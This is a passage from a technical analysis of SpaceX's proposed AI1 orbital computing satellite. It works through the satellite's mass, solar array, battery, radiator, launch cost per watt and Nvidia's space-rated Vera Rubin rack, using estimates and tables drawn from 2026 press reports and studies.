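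SpaceX probably rounded the figure as well. Anything from 65 to 75 kilowatts per ton could round to 70, which puts the mass between 2.0 and 2.3 tons. Whether SpaceX included propellant makes little difference, because raising a two-ton satellite from 275 to 600 km takes about 16 kg of it with an electric thruster, on top of the 13 kg calculated earlier for resisting drag.

### The three-ton satellite in the May letter

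The only mass SpaceX has stated for a computing satellite is 3,000 kg, in the letter of 29 May. That is 40 percent more than 2.14 tons, although SpaceX announced AI1 only ten days after the letter.

The letter used the mass in a safety analysis, which may explain part of the difference. For a given area, a heavier satellite takes longer to fall out of orbit after its thrusters fail, so a high mass estimate is the cautious choice. SpaceX may also have filed the mass of a design it expected to build soon and advertised an efficiency it hoped to reach later. If AI1 weighs 3 tons, it provides 50 kilowatts of peak compute per ton, half the January target. At 2.14 tons, it reaches 70 percent of that target.

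### A large step from flown satellites

At 2.14 tons, AI1 would generate about 70 watts per kilogram, four to five times as much as a Starlink V2 Mini and six times as much as a V3. It would generate more than seven times the power of a V3 but weigh only about 13 percent more, based on the Mobile Internet Resource Center's figure of 1,900 kg for the V3. Even the space station's roll-out arrays produce only about 59 watts per kilogram of their own mass. At 3 tons, AI1 would still generate about three times as much power per kilogram as a V2 Mini.

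Part of this step comes from leaving out the large antennas that Starlink satellites carry, which is one reason Musk called the AI satellite "actually much simpler".

In Turyshev's model, each kilowatt of computing requires 5.6 square meters of new solar array and 2.5 square meters of radiator surface. Per average kilowatt, AI1 has 5.0 square meters of array and 1.8 square meters of radiator surface, counting both faces of the radiator. The areas are fairly similar, but Turyshev's satellite weighs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, while AI1 would weigh 17.9 kg. SpaceX therefore has to build arrays and radiators that are much lighter per square meter, carry less battery, or both.

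Forethought thinks the radiator, at least, could be much lighter. It estimates that carbon-fiber panels with selective coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram of cooling system, compared with about 13 for radiators of the space station's generation. So far, only prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties.

### Satellites per launch

A Starship carrying 100 tons could hold 46 satellites of 2.14 tons each. Together they would provide an average of 5.5 megawatts of compute and a peak of 6.9 megawatts.

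This is within the published range of 30 to 50 satellites. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026) presents that range as the expected load, and Kennedy's *Is Starmind Realistic?* (2026) attributes it to SpaceX via the news site Teslarati. Neither cites a SpaceX document for it. Thirty to 50 satellites would weigh 64 to 107 tons at 2.14 tons each, or 90 to 150 tons at 3 tons each.

A rocket can carry less into a sun-synchronous orbit than it can when flying east. A rocket launched east from Florida gains about 0.4 km per second from Earth's rotation, but one bound for a sun-synchronous orbit gets no such help and has to cancel a little of that motion. If an upper stage weighs 150 tons without propellant and can carry 100 tons of cargo eastward, it can carry only about 70 tons into a sun-synchronous orbit. That would be 32 satellites, or 3.8 megawatts of average compute, near the bottom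 of the published range.

Starship has not yet carried anything close to 100 tons of satellites. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September and deployed 26 Starlink V3 satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). On 13 November it deployed another 26. Estimates of 1,200 to 1,900 kg per satellite put each load at about 31 to 49 tons. These were test flights, so their loads don't show the rocket's limit.

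### Mass or volume

The rocket could also run out of room before it reaches its weight limit. The cylinder considered earlier, 8 meters wide and 10 meters tall, holds about 500 cubic meters. A 100-ton load of 2.14-ton satellites would have about 10.7 cubic meters for each satellite, including the gaps between them. If a folded AI1 needs more than that, fewer will fit than the weight limit allows.

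A rough estimate comes close to this threshold. The folded solar blanket takes up 1.8 cubic meters with the padding assumed earlier. Radiator panels totaling 110 square meters take up 3.3 cubic meters if each is 3 cm thick, and a compute module the size of a server rack takes up a little under 2 cubic meters. Allowing another 2 cubic meters for the booms, battery, thrusters, lasers and frame brings the total to about 9.

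Satellites of this shape won't fill the bay. If they occupied 70 percent of it, 39 would fit, with a total mass of 84 tons and 4.7 megawatts of average compute. A rocket that can lift 100 tons would then run out of space first, while one that can lift 70 tons would reach its mass limit first. A taller cargo bay or a thinner radiator would change how many fit, so 46 satellites is best treated as an upper estimate for a 2.14-ton satellite and a 100-ton load.

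### Launches for a gigawatt

The roughly 8,300 AI1 satellites needed for a gigawatt of average compute would weigh 17,900 tons. At 46 satellites per launch, they would take 181 Starship flights, so Musk's goal of one gigawatt a year would mean a launch every two days. In the June video he said SpaceX was sending around 2,500 tons a year to orbit, about a seventh of what is needed.

Musk's later goals fit the January target of 100 kilowatts per ton better than they fit AI1's efficiency. In *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today*, he expects SpaceX to be launching a million tons a year in about three years, and perhaps 100 gigawatts of computing a year in three and a half. At 70 kilowatts per ton, a million tons would provide 70 gigawatts of peak compute and 56 on average. To reach 100 gigawatts a year with AI1, SpaceX would need to launch about 1.4 million tons a year if the goal means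 peak compute, or about 1.8 million if it means average compute.

Kennedy calculates that the full constellation of a million satellites would take 20,000 to 33,333 launches, at 30 to 50 satellites per flight. At one launch an hour, another of Musk's goals, this would take 2.3 to 3.8 years. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would then have to replace 200,000 of them a year. At 46 per flight, that would require about 12 launches a day for as long as the constellation operated.

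### Launch cost per watt

The cost of launching one watt of computing is the launch price per kilogram multiplied by the mass per watt. A 2.14-ton satellite with an average load of 120 kilowatts has a mass of 17.9 grams per watt. The table applies several launch prices to AI1 and to a satellite of 40 grams per watt, the example Turyshev uses in his cost comparison.

| Launch price | Cost of a 100-ton flight | AI1, 17.9 g/W | Turyshev's example, 40 g/W |
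|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400/kg | $340 million | $61/W | $136/W |
| $1,000/kg | $100 million | $18/W | $40/W |
| $200/kg | $20 million | $3.60/W | $8/W |
| $100/kg | $10 million | $1.80/W | $4/W |

The top row is roughly the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch to low orbit. The other rows depend on Starship. If a Starship flight costs $10 million but carries only 70 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit, the price rises from $100 to $143 per kilogram, and launching AI1 costs $2.60 per watt.

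Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that 1,000 GPUs in orbit could require more than 16 tons of hardware. It estimates launch costs of about $74,000 per GPU on Falcon 9 and $1,600 on Starship at SpaceX's long-term target price. The Starship figure implies a price of about $100 per kilogram.

The estimate of 16 tons per 1,000 GPUs looks optimistic for AI1. If one satellite carries 72 GPUs, as in the rack Musk used for comparison, it weighs about 30 kg per GPU, nearly twice the estimate. The estimate would fit the January target of 100 kilowatts per ton, since 1,000 such GPUs draw about 1,670 kilowatts on average and would weigh 16.7 tons at that ratio. At AI1's mass and $100 per kilogram, launch would cost almost $3,000 per GPU, a modest addition to processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At the Falcon 9 price implied by Space Insider's figures, launch would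 cost more than $130,000 per GPU.

A price of $100 per kilogram requires frequent reuse of the whole rocket. SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin are trying to lower the cost per kilogram through greater lift, larger cargo bays and reuse (The Aerospace Corporation, 2026). PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that full reuse could cut SpaceX's internal launch costs by about 80 percent at scale. An 80 percent cut reaches $100 only if SpaceX already launches for $500 per kilogram, far below what it charges customers. If SpaceX's cost is $1,500 per kilogram, the same cut would lower it to $300, or $5.40 per watt for AI1.

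SpaceX has made progress toward full reuse. On 14 November, the launch tower caught the upper stage after an orbital flight for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). But Xinhua reported that the booster on the same flight missed its planned return and came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight, and to keep costs low it would also need to refly them quickly with little repair.

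### What power and cooling cost on the ground

A satellite replaces a data center's building, power equipment, cooling and purchased electricity, but both need processors.

Turyshev uses $10 to $40 per watt as the cost of infrastructure on the ground. At $1,000 per kilogram, launching AI1 would cost $18 per watt, which exceeds the low end of this range even without the cost of the satellite. At $100 per kilogram, launch would cost less than a fifth of the low end.

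Electricity costs less than the debate about power might suggest. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an efficient data center with a PUE of 1.1 pays about $0.77 a year for electricity per watt of computing, or $3.90 over five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 for a five-year life would cost $3.60 per watt, slightly less than that electricity.

Google's study of Project Suncatcher, its proposed orbital data centers, uses a similar comparison. According to The Next Web, Google expects launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and the cost of computing in space could then be comparable to the cost of energy for a data center on the ground. AI1's published figures support this result only for launch costs. SpaceX also has to pay for the solar arrays, the radiator and the other equipment needed to turn sunlight into usable power.

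A data center's building and electrical equipment can last 20 years, while AI1 is expected to last five, so SpaceX would need four satellites to provide the same service. Over 20 years, the ground infrastructure and electricity together cost roughly $25 to $55 per watt, ignoring interest. To break even, each satellite, excluding its computer, could cost $6.40 to $13.90 per watt, or $0.8 to $1.7 million in total.

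At $100 per kilogram, launch takes $214,000 of that amount. This leaves about $0.55 to $1.45 million for operations and for building everything except the computer. If those parts weigh 1,500 kg, SpaceX has to make them for roughly $370 to $970 per kilogram. Outside estimates put even Starlink satellites, among the cheapest ever built, near $1,000 per kilogram. AI1's simpler design and large production runs could lower the cost, but very light structures usually cost more per kilogram than heavy ones. At a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, AI1 can't break even on these assumptions, because launch alone costs $2.1 million.

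### Independent cost models

Turyshev's May study combines launch and construction in one condition for an orbital data center that serves customers on Earth:

$$(L+B)\,m + C_{\text{link}} + C_{\text{ops}} \lesssim C_{\text{ground}}$$

L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost per kilogram of building the satellite, and m is its mass per kilowatt of computing. The next two terms are the costs of communications with the ground and of operations. The right side is the cost of infrastructure on the ground, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.

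A satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt leaves only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together, even if communications and operations cost nothing. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. AI1, at 17.9 kg per kilowatt, leaves $560 to $2,240 per kilogram, or $400 to $1,600 if it weighs 3 tons. The mass per kilowatt therefore matters as much as the price per kilogram.

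According to the study, an orbital data center would also have to run at high utilization for a long time and exchange little data with the ground for each unit of energy it used. Turyshev sees better early prospects for computers that process data collected in space, which reduces how much satellites must send down, and for computers added to communications satellites that already have the necessary links.

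In November, Turyshev followed up with a paper on total costs. Tomaswick (2026) reports in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* that orbital data centers would cost 19 to 29 percent more than those on the ground at current electricity prices, even with launch at $100 per kilogram. The costs would be equal if electricity on the ground reached about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price is more than three times what industrial data centers pay in states such as Texas, and higher than even California's 21 cents.

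The paper assumes that operators replace the computers every four years. Keeping the solar arrays and replacing only the computers would cut cargo mass by 43 percent compared with replacing whole satellites, but it would lower the cost of each unit of computing by only 10 percent, because new processors and memory are expensive. Replacing only the processors would make computing 15 percent more expensive than replacing all the computer hardware, because the old memory and networking would slow the new chips and reduce output by 17 percent. SpaceX has announced no provision for replacing AI1's parts in orbit, but on these figures discarding the whole satellite is a modest disadvantage.

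AI1 would also need much less replacement mass than this model assumes. According to Tomaswick, maintaining one gigawatt takes 12,000 tons of new hardware a year, or 2.3 Starship flights a week. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites replaced every five years would take about 3,600 tons a year. At $100 per kilogram, launch would then cost $0.36 instead of $1.20 a year for each watt of computing.

That saving of $0.84 is about half of what AI1 would need to compete with data centers on the ground. In Turyshev's model, the costs become equal when the electricity price rises from 8 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds about $1.64 a year per watt on the ground at a PUE of 1.1. SpaceX would most likely have to save the other half through cheaper construction. A 3-ton satellite would save about $0.70, and one that failed after three years would lose much of the advantage.

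Forethought is more optimistic. It expects Starship to reach the cost and launch rate needed for large-scale orbital computing within three to five years if development stays roughly on track. By then, it suggests, a chip shortage could limit growth more than launch capacity does. Eric Berger of Ars Technica was less confident. According to Basenor, he concluded in a July cost analysis that the business case doesn't work at the scale SpaceX proposes unless Starship performs exceptionally well.

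In all of these assessments, today's launch prices are far too high. The launch price matters most until it falls to a few hundred dollars per kilogram, after which the cost of building the satellite matters more. Cutting the launch price from $1,000 to $100 per kilogram would save about $16 per watt for AI1, and launching for free would save only another $1.80. Changing the cost of building the satellite by $500 per kilogram would change the total by about $9 per watt. SpaceX has published no construction cost for AI1.

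### Paying more for faster growth

SpaceX also argues on its Starmind page that orbital computing is the fastest way to expand, because electricity is increasingly hard to find on Earth. According to Space Insider, connecting a large new data center to the grid takes five to eight years in the United States and Europe. A company that can't get power at any reasonable price might accept computing that costs 19 to 29 percent more, especially since AI processors become outdated within a few years.

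But SpaceX would have to launch satellites in large numbers to relieve the shortage. Turyshev calculates from projected electricity use that the average load of US data centers will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year between 2023 and 2028. Matching that growth with AI1 satellites would take roughly 620 to 1,670 fully loaded Starship flights a year, and Starship had made only 15 test flights by mid-November 2026.

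## July and August 2026: the power budget is raised

Less than six weeks after presenting AI1, SpaceX raised the satellite's power budget. On 16 July, Musk announced on X that its power would peak at about 250 kilowatts, with help from a battery, and average about 160, according to Basenor, a Tesla accessories seller whose news blog links to his post. The June figures were a peak of 150 kilowatts and an average of 120.

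Musk said GPUs that run inference (using a finished model to answer requests) around the clock use about two-thirds of their peak power on average. Two-thirds of the 250-kilowatt peak is 167 kilowatts, slightly more than the new average. In June the average was 80 percent of the peak. The new ratio suits a satellite that runs inference, but a long training job would use more power on average.

SpaceX's Starmind page still listed 150 and 120 kilowatts on 19 August, and press reports mixed old and new figures. Noqta's *SpaceX and NVIDIA Partner to Build an AI Supercomputer in Orbit* (2026), which relies on the news site Interesting Engineering, combined a 210-kilowatt array with the June figures for the computer. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* also reported a 210-kilowatt array, along with an average compute load of up to 175 kilowatts and a radiator of 1,700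 square feet (158 square meters). In October, Jin reported arrays of more than 250 kilowatts and a wingspan of more than 75 meters.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Array | Average compute | Peak compute | Radiator | Wingspan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX | 150 kW | 120 kW | 150 kW | 110 m² | 70 m |
| 16 July | Musk, via Basenor | – | 160 kW | 250 kW | – | – |
| 5 August | Noqta | 210 kW | 120 kW | 150 kW | – | 70 m |
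| Late August | Engadget | 210 kW | 175 kW | – | 158 m² | – |
| 2 October | Jin | over 250 kW | – | – | – | over 75 m |

Noqta's combination of figures is unlikely, because it leaves 90 kilowatts for losses and equipment that should need about 15 kilowatts. Engadget's figures are much more consistent with each other, because they all rise by similar proportions from June. The array is 40 percent larger, the radiator is 44 percent larger, and the average compute load is 46 percent higher.

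The averages of 160 and 175 kilowatts may describe the same satellite at different ages. With the losses assumed for the June design, a new 210-kilowatt array could supply the computer with 188 kilowatts in sunlight, or about 180 averaged over a year with eclipses. If the array lost 13 percent of its output in five years, as estimated earlier from the space station's wings, it could supply 163 kilowatts in sunlight. Engadget's 175 kilowatts would then describe a new satellite and Musk's 160 an old one. It is equally possible that SpaceX raised the average again between July and August.

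### Nvidia's Rubin rack

SpaceX raised the power budget to run a new computer, which Basenor reports is a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to the GB300 rack. Like the GB300, it has 72 GPUs, but they need more electricity. Industry estimates put the version for data centers on the ground at about 190 kilowatts in its most efficient setting and 230 in its fastest. That is 2.6 to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including each one's share of the rack's other equipment, compared with 1.9 for the GB300.

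AI1's June peak of 150 kilowatts would have been too low for either the rack's efficient setting, at 190 kilowatts, or its faster one, at 230. The new peak is 20 kilowatts above the faster setting, and two-thirds of 230 is 153, close to the new average. In sunlight, a 210-kilowatt array could run the rack almost continuously in its efficient setting, since it can supply 188 of the 190 kilowatts. A training job that kept the rack at 230 kilowatts would soon drain the battery, so the operators would have to slow the job down.

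SpaceX announced on 4 August that it was designing the compute payload with Nvidia, using Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026). On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, held the same day, Musk described the satellite's computer as an optimized NVL72 and said SpaceX would use the same form on the ground, where it would be simpler and cheaper than a conventional rack, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. He also said SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia's technology. SpaceX's Starmind page still described the satellite as open to chips from any supplier, which may remain true of later versions.

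NVIDIA (2026) confirmed on 24 August that the first Starmind satellite would be based on an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72. The company said it was working with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, to adapt the system for orbit while keeping the architecture and software used on the ground. It gave no power draw or coolant temperature for the space version.

Some coverage greatly understated the computer's performance. Noqta reported that each satellite has up to 25 times the AI computing power of an H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. Techstrong IT and Engadget apply that figure to Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module. If it applied to the whole satellite, each of the 72 new GPUs would be about a third as fast as an H100.

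Radiation could reduce how much useful work the satellite gets from its electricity. A charged particle can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and newer chips are more vulnerable because their smaller transistors use less charge to represent each bit. Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania told Engadget that computers can detect and sometimes correct such errors, but doing so repeatedly slows them down. If corrections and repeated calculations took up 5 percent of the computer's time, 160 kilowatts in orbit would do the work of 152 on the ground. Google's tests suggest that one of its TPU systems could nevertheless operate in orbit for five years, which is AI1's expected life.

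Engadget also notes that hardware problems interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 as often as every three hours. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs. At the same failure rate, a satellite with 72 GPUs would have an interruption about once a month, but no technician could replace the faulty part.

### A larger array

The June array generates less than the new average of 160 kilowatts, so SpaceX has to make the array larger, use better cells, or both.

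With conversion losses and other equipment included, a computer that uses 160 kilowatts needs about 179 kilowatts from the array. To generate that from June's 600 square meters, silicon cells would need an efficiency rating on the ground of about 30 percent, slightly above their theoretical limit. Multi-junction cells could generate enough from the same area. At the 353 watts per square meter calculated earlier for a warm, new panel, they would produce 212 kilowatts, almost exactly the reported figure. But at $100 per watt, they would cost about $21 million per satellite.

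Noqta puts the 210-kilowatt array's output at 250 watts per square meter, the same as in June, which implies an area of 840 square meters. The table shows how deep the wings would have to be for several array sizes if the satellite kept its 70-meter span and the central 10 meters had no cells.

| Basis for the array's size | Power | Area | Depth of wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June design | 150 kW | 600 m² | 10.0 m |
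| 160 kW for the computer alone | 160 kW | 640 m² | 10.7 m |
| Losses and other equipment added | 179 kW | 716 m² | 11.9 m |
| Computer's average is 80% of array output, as in June | 200 kW | 800 m² | 13.3 m |
| Reported in August | 210 kW | 840 m² | 14.0 m |
| 160 kW even during the longest eclipses | 234 kW | 936 m² | 15.6 m |

All of these arrays fit within a 70-meter span with deeper wings, so the higher power is consistent with an unchanged wingspan. With 840 square meters of blanket, the booms would have to carry 40 percent more tension to keep it equally taut. If the booms were no stiffer, the wings would also sway about 18 percent more slowly, a modest change compared with the difference between AI1 and the much longer March design.

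Engadget says the satellite's orbit keeps it facing the Sun 98 percent of the time. Even a dawn-dusk orbit is in sunlight for only 95.7 percent of the year at 600 km, but the figure rises to 98 percent at about 900 km. SpaceX may therefore be planning a higher orbit than press reports gave in June, and its sample layout for the FCC includes satellites at about 900 km.

Jin's October figure of 250 kilowatts would require enlarging the array again. At 250 watts per square meter, it would need 1,000 square meters, or wings about 15 meters deep on a 75-meter span with the same gap. An array of that size could keep the computer at 160 kilowatts through the longest eclipses even after losing 6 percent of its output. Jin puts the figure 20 percent above the International Space Station's output, which fits the station's present output of around 210 kilowatts but not the 240 kilowatts its original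 wings generated when new.

However, the October figure may be a misreading of the battery-assisted peak from July, since both are 250 kilowatts. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) applies the figure to the whole satellite. The wider wingspan in Jin's report is better evidence that the array itself changed.

SatNews also gives a throughput of 10 terabits per second, ten times what Musk expected in June for AI1's laser links. With terminals like those in the June estimate, the links would use 5 to 10 kilowatts instead of 0.5 to 1. SpaceX would probably use fewer, faster terminals, but communications could still become a noticeable part of the power budget.

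### How a battery supplies the peak

Suppose a 200-kilowatt array has to support ten minutes of computing at 250 kilowatts. The simple difference is 50 kilowatts, or 8.3 kilowatt-hours over ten minutes. But the array delivers only 184 kilowatts after conversion losses, and the other equipment needs 5, so the battery has to provide

$$E = (250 + 5 - 184)\ \text{kW} \times \tfrac{10}{60}\ \text{h} \approx 12\ \text{kWh}$$

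At 80 usable watt-hours per kilogram, the cells would weigh about 150 kg. A battery is a lighter way to raise the peak than a larger array, which would add about 310 square meters and roughly 460 kg to supply the extra 71 kilowatts directly.

The cells would also have to release their energy quickly. They would hold about 30 kilowatt-hours when new, so supplying 71 kilowatts would drain them completely in about 25 minutes if the computer kept running. Many high-capacity cells can't sustain that rate without overheating or wearing out early. SpaceX could use cells designed for high power, which usually store less energy per kilogram, or install a larger battery.

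After the peak, the battery needs about 13 kilowatt-hours to recharge, because a tenth of the energy is lost. If the computer returns to 160 kilowatts, the array has 19 kilowatts left over for the battery and recharging takes about 41 minutes; if demand falls to 115 kilowatts, it takes about 12 minutes. A computer that alternates between 250 kilowatts for ten minutes and 115 kilowatts for 20 minutes averages 160 kilowatts, and the battery recharges fully each time. Musk's figures are therefore workable in sunlight if the peaks are short and quieter periods follow them.

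Eclipses limit peaks much more. A 12-kilowatt-hour battery could supply about 35 kilowatts through a 21-minute eclipse, enough for the other equipment and idling processors, but it would be empty at sunrise. The battery would have to recharge, supply one ten-minute peak and recharge again before the next eclipse. With the computer otherwise at 160 kilowatts, this would take about 92 minutes, but orbits with the longest eclipses have only 76 minutes of sunlight. The operators could fit in one peak per orbit by lowering the normal load to 155 kilowatts. With the processors idling in shadow, the average over the whole orbit would be about 138 kilowatts.

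A battery large enough to keep the computer at 160 kilowatts through the longest eclipse would weigh about 710 kg. It could also supply much longer peaks during the nine months without eclipses, but that is a lot of weight to add when the satellite can slow its computer down instead.

### More heat to shed

The new average power would be difficult to cool with June's 110-square-meter radiator. Even without losses or heat absorbed from Earth, shedding 160 kilowatts requires an average radiator temperature of about 72°C, and 250 kilowatts requires 113°C. The table includes heat from losses, other equipment and Earth, for both the June radiator and the larger one Engadget reported. It assumes that Engadget's 158 square meters, like June's 110, is the area of one side.

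| Compute load | Heat from the equipment | 110 m² radiator | 158 m² radiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW, June average | 136 kW | 67°C | – |
| 160 kW, July average | 179 kW | 89°C | 60°C |
| 175 kW, August average | 196 kW | 97°C | 67°C |
| 250 kW, sustained peak | 271 kW | 126°C | 93°C |

The larger radiator would run at the same temperature at 175 kilowatts as the June radiator did at 120. SpaceX seems to have enlarged the radiator in proportion to the computer's heat and kept the original operating temperature. If so, the coolant would still be too hot for the Rubin servers Nvidia sells for use on the ground. Those servers would require a radiator temperature of 50°C, at which the 158-square-meter radiator could handle about 138 kilowatts of computing. An average of 160 kilowatts would need about 182 square meters. SpaceX could avoid enlarging the radiator again if Nvidia's version for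 orbit can use warmer coolant.

Short peaks are easier to cool than long ones because the coolant and radiator take time to warm up. If the larger radiator weighs 5 kg per square meter, has the heat capacity of aluminum and uses 100 kg of water-based coolant, a jump from 160 to 250 kilowatts initially warms it by about 5 degrees a minute. After ten minutes it has risen from 60°C to roughly 85°C, three-quarters of the way to its final temperature. A one-minute peak would hardly matter, but for a ten-minute peak the chips must tolerate nearly as much heat as they would running continuously at the higher power. A larger battery would not reduce this heating.

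### What the extra power does to the mass

SpaceX left the efficiency figure on its page at 70 kilowatts per ton and gave no new mass. If that ratio still applied to peak power, a 250-kilowatt satellite would weigh 3.6 tons. At the earlier mass of 2.14 tons, the ratio would be 117 kilowatts per ton, above even the January target of 100. An unchanged mass is hard to believe, since the array, radiator and battery all have to grow.

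A rough estimate falls between the two. Another 240 square meters of array at 1.5 kg per square meter adds 360 kg, 48 square meters of radiator at 5 kg per square meter adds 240 kg, and the battery for ten-minute peaks adds 150 kg. The satellite would then weigh about 2.9 tons, not counting any difference in mass between the Rubin computer and the one SpaceX assumed in June. That is close to the 3 tons in the May letter to the FCC. Dividing the array's 210 kilowatts by 70 kilowatts per ton also gives 3 tons, which may be a coincidence.

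At 2.9 tons, AI1 would provide 86 kilowatts of peak compute per ton, compared with 70. But its average would be 55 kilowatts per ton, about the same as the 56 calculated for June. The higher peak comes mainly from the battery, which supplies a lot of power for its mass but only for minutes at a time.

A Starship with a 100-ton load could carry 34 of these satellites, compared with 46 of the June design. Their combined average power of 5.4 megawatts would be almost the same as that of the 46 earlier satellites. Each would take up more space, about 11 cubic meters when folded by the same method as in June, so only about 31 would fit in the cargo bay assumed earlier.

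The higher power therefore barely changes the launch cost per watt of average compute. Engadget cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that orbital data centers need launch prices of $50 to $100 per kilogram to be economical. At those prices, launching the enlarged AI1 would cost about $0.90 to $1.80 per watt.

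## November and December 2026: the compute module and the mass left for the rest

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, the version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that SpaceX plans to fly on its Starmind satellites. The space version weighs about half a metric ton, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), which reported on a briefing by Nvidia vice president Ian Buck. Knowing the computer's mass makes it possible to work out how light AI1's arrays, radiator and other parts have to be.

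### The space version of the rack

NVIDIA (2026) describes Kyber Galaxy as a joint design with SpaceX, and the company plans to offer the same architecture to other space companies. Kyber Galaxy has the same processors as the rack on the ground, 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Each of its 18 compute blades holds four GPUs and two CPUs, and another nine blades hold the switches that connect the GPUs.

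The main mechanical change is that Kyber Galaxy's blades plug into a midplane, a circuit board that replaces the ground rack's spine and cables. Nvidia aims for a third of the ground rack's mass and volume, according to its technical blog (NVIDIA, 2026). It also chose materials that release little vapor in a vacuum, and designed the system to tolerate radiation and recover when a particle flips a bit.

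SemiAnalysis blames midplane problems for the reported delay of a future Nvidia ground rack, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Despite the similar name, that rack is a different product from Kyber Galaxy and connects many more processors. Kyber Galaxy's midplane should be easier to make, but it also has to survive a rocket launch.

Nvidia hasn't published Kyber Galaxy's power draw. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) gives the ground rack's rating as 156 to 227 kilowatts. Nvidia puts the space version's peak at 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion low-precision calculations per second. That is 50 petaflops per GPU, the same as on the ground, so the processors probably use about the same amount of power at full speed. Musk's July power figures would cover a computer of this kind.

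### What the half ton includes

TechSpot found it unclear whether the half ton includes the radiators, solar arrays and surrounding satellite. It probably doesn't, because according to Nvidia's product page, Nvidia provides the computing system while its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling and communications.

Judging by weight, too, the half ton must be the computer alone, perhaps with the metal plates that carry coolant over the chips. A 150-kilowatt array would weigh 600 kg even at 250 watts per kilogram, which is far better than any array in NASA's survey. A very light cooling system for AI1 would weigh nearly 400 kg, leaving only about 100 kg of the half ton for 108 processors, their circuit boards and the enclosure.

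If the half ton is a third of the ground rack's mass, that rack weighs about 1.5 tons. At AI1's most likely June mass of 2.14 tons, an unmodified rack would have left 0.64 tons for everything else, barely enough for the 600-kg array. SpaceX needed a lighter computer to approach 70 kilowatts per ton.

### A mass budget for the June design

Subtracting the computer from 2.14 tons leaves 1.64 tons for the arrays, radiator, battery, structure, propulsion and communications. Neither company has published a mass for any of these parts. The table uses ranges from the studies cited earlier where available and assumptions elsewhere.

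| Part | Mass | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute module | 0.50 t | Nvidia's figure, taken as the computer alone |
| Solar array, 150 kW | 0.60, 1.00 or 1.50 t | Assumed 250, 150 or 100 W/kg |
| Cooling system, 136 kW of heat | 0.38, 0.55 or 0.80 t | Forethought's 360 and 170 W/kg; the middle value assumes 5 kg per m² of radiator |
| Battery | 0.16 t | 12 kWh, at the low end of the published range of 75–150 usable Wh/kg |
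| Everything else | 0.35 t | Assumed |

The battery is large enough to keep the satellite's equipment running and the processors idling through a 21-minute eclipse. A better one, storing 150 usable watt-hours per kilogram, would weigh 80 kg. Running the computer at a constant 101 kilowatts through sunlight and shadow would take a battery of 240 to 490 kg.

The last row allows 100 kg for power electronics and cabling, 75 kg for laser terminals, 75 kg for thrusters and propellant, and 100 kg for the frame, pointing system, flight computers and radios. A Starlink V2 Mini weighs 575 to 740 kg including its arrays and antennas, so a total of 350 kg for these parts is plausible but far from certain.

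Cabling could upset that estimate, because its mass depends strongly on the array's voltage. For a fixed percentage loss, the mass of the wire is

$$m = \frac{\rho_e\,\rho_m\,(2L)^2\,P}{f\,V^2}$$

where ρ<sub>e</sub> is the metal's electrical resistivity, ρ<sub>m</sub> its density, L the average distance from the cells to the satellite's body, P the power, f the share lost and V the voltage. With aluminum wire, an average distance of 17.5 meters and a 2 percent loss, AI1's two wings would need about 30 kg of wire at 150 volts but 280 kg at 50 volts. High voltages bring their own problem, since the thin electrically charged gas in low orbit can cause arcs between cells. The space station's arrays run at about 160 volts. SpaceX hasn't published AI1's voltage.

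The next table gives the total mass of the satellite for each combination of array and cooling system, with the other parts unchanged.

| Array | Light cooling, 0.38 t | Middle, 0.55 t | Heavy, 0.80 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W/kg | 1.99 t | 2.16 t | 2.41 t |
| 150 W/kg | 2.39 t | 2.56 t | 2.81 t |
| 100 W/kg | 2.89 t | 3.06 t | 3.31 t |

Only the best array combined with the lightest cooling system weighs less than 2.14 tons. The best array with the middle cooling system is 20 kg over, which is well within the rounding of SpaceX's figure. An array at 150 watts per kilogram is too heavy with any of the cooling systems, even though NASA's survey found none better than 140.

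With the middle cooling system, the array would have to produce about 260 watts per kilogram, which means weighing just under 1 kg per square meter. With the lightest one, 200 watts per kilogram would be enough. The space station's roll-out arrays produce about 59 watts per kilogram and weigh almost 3 kg per square meter.

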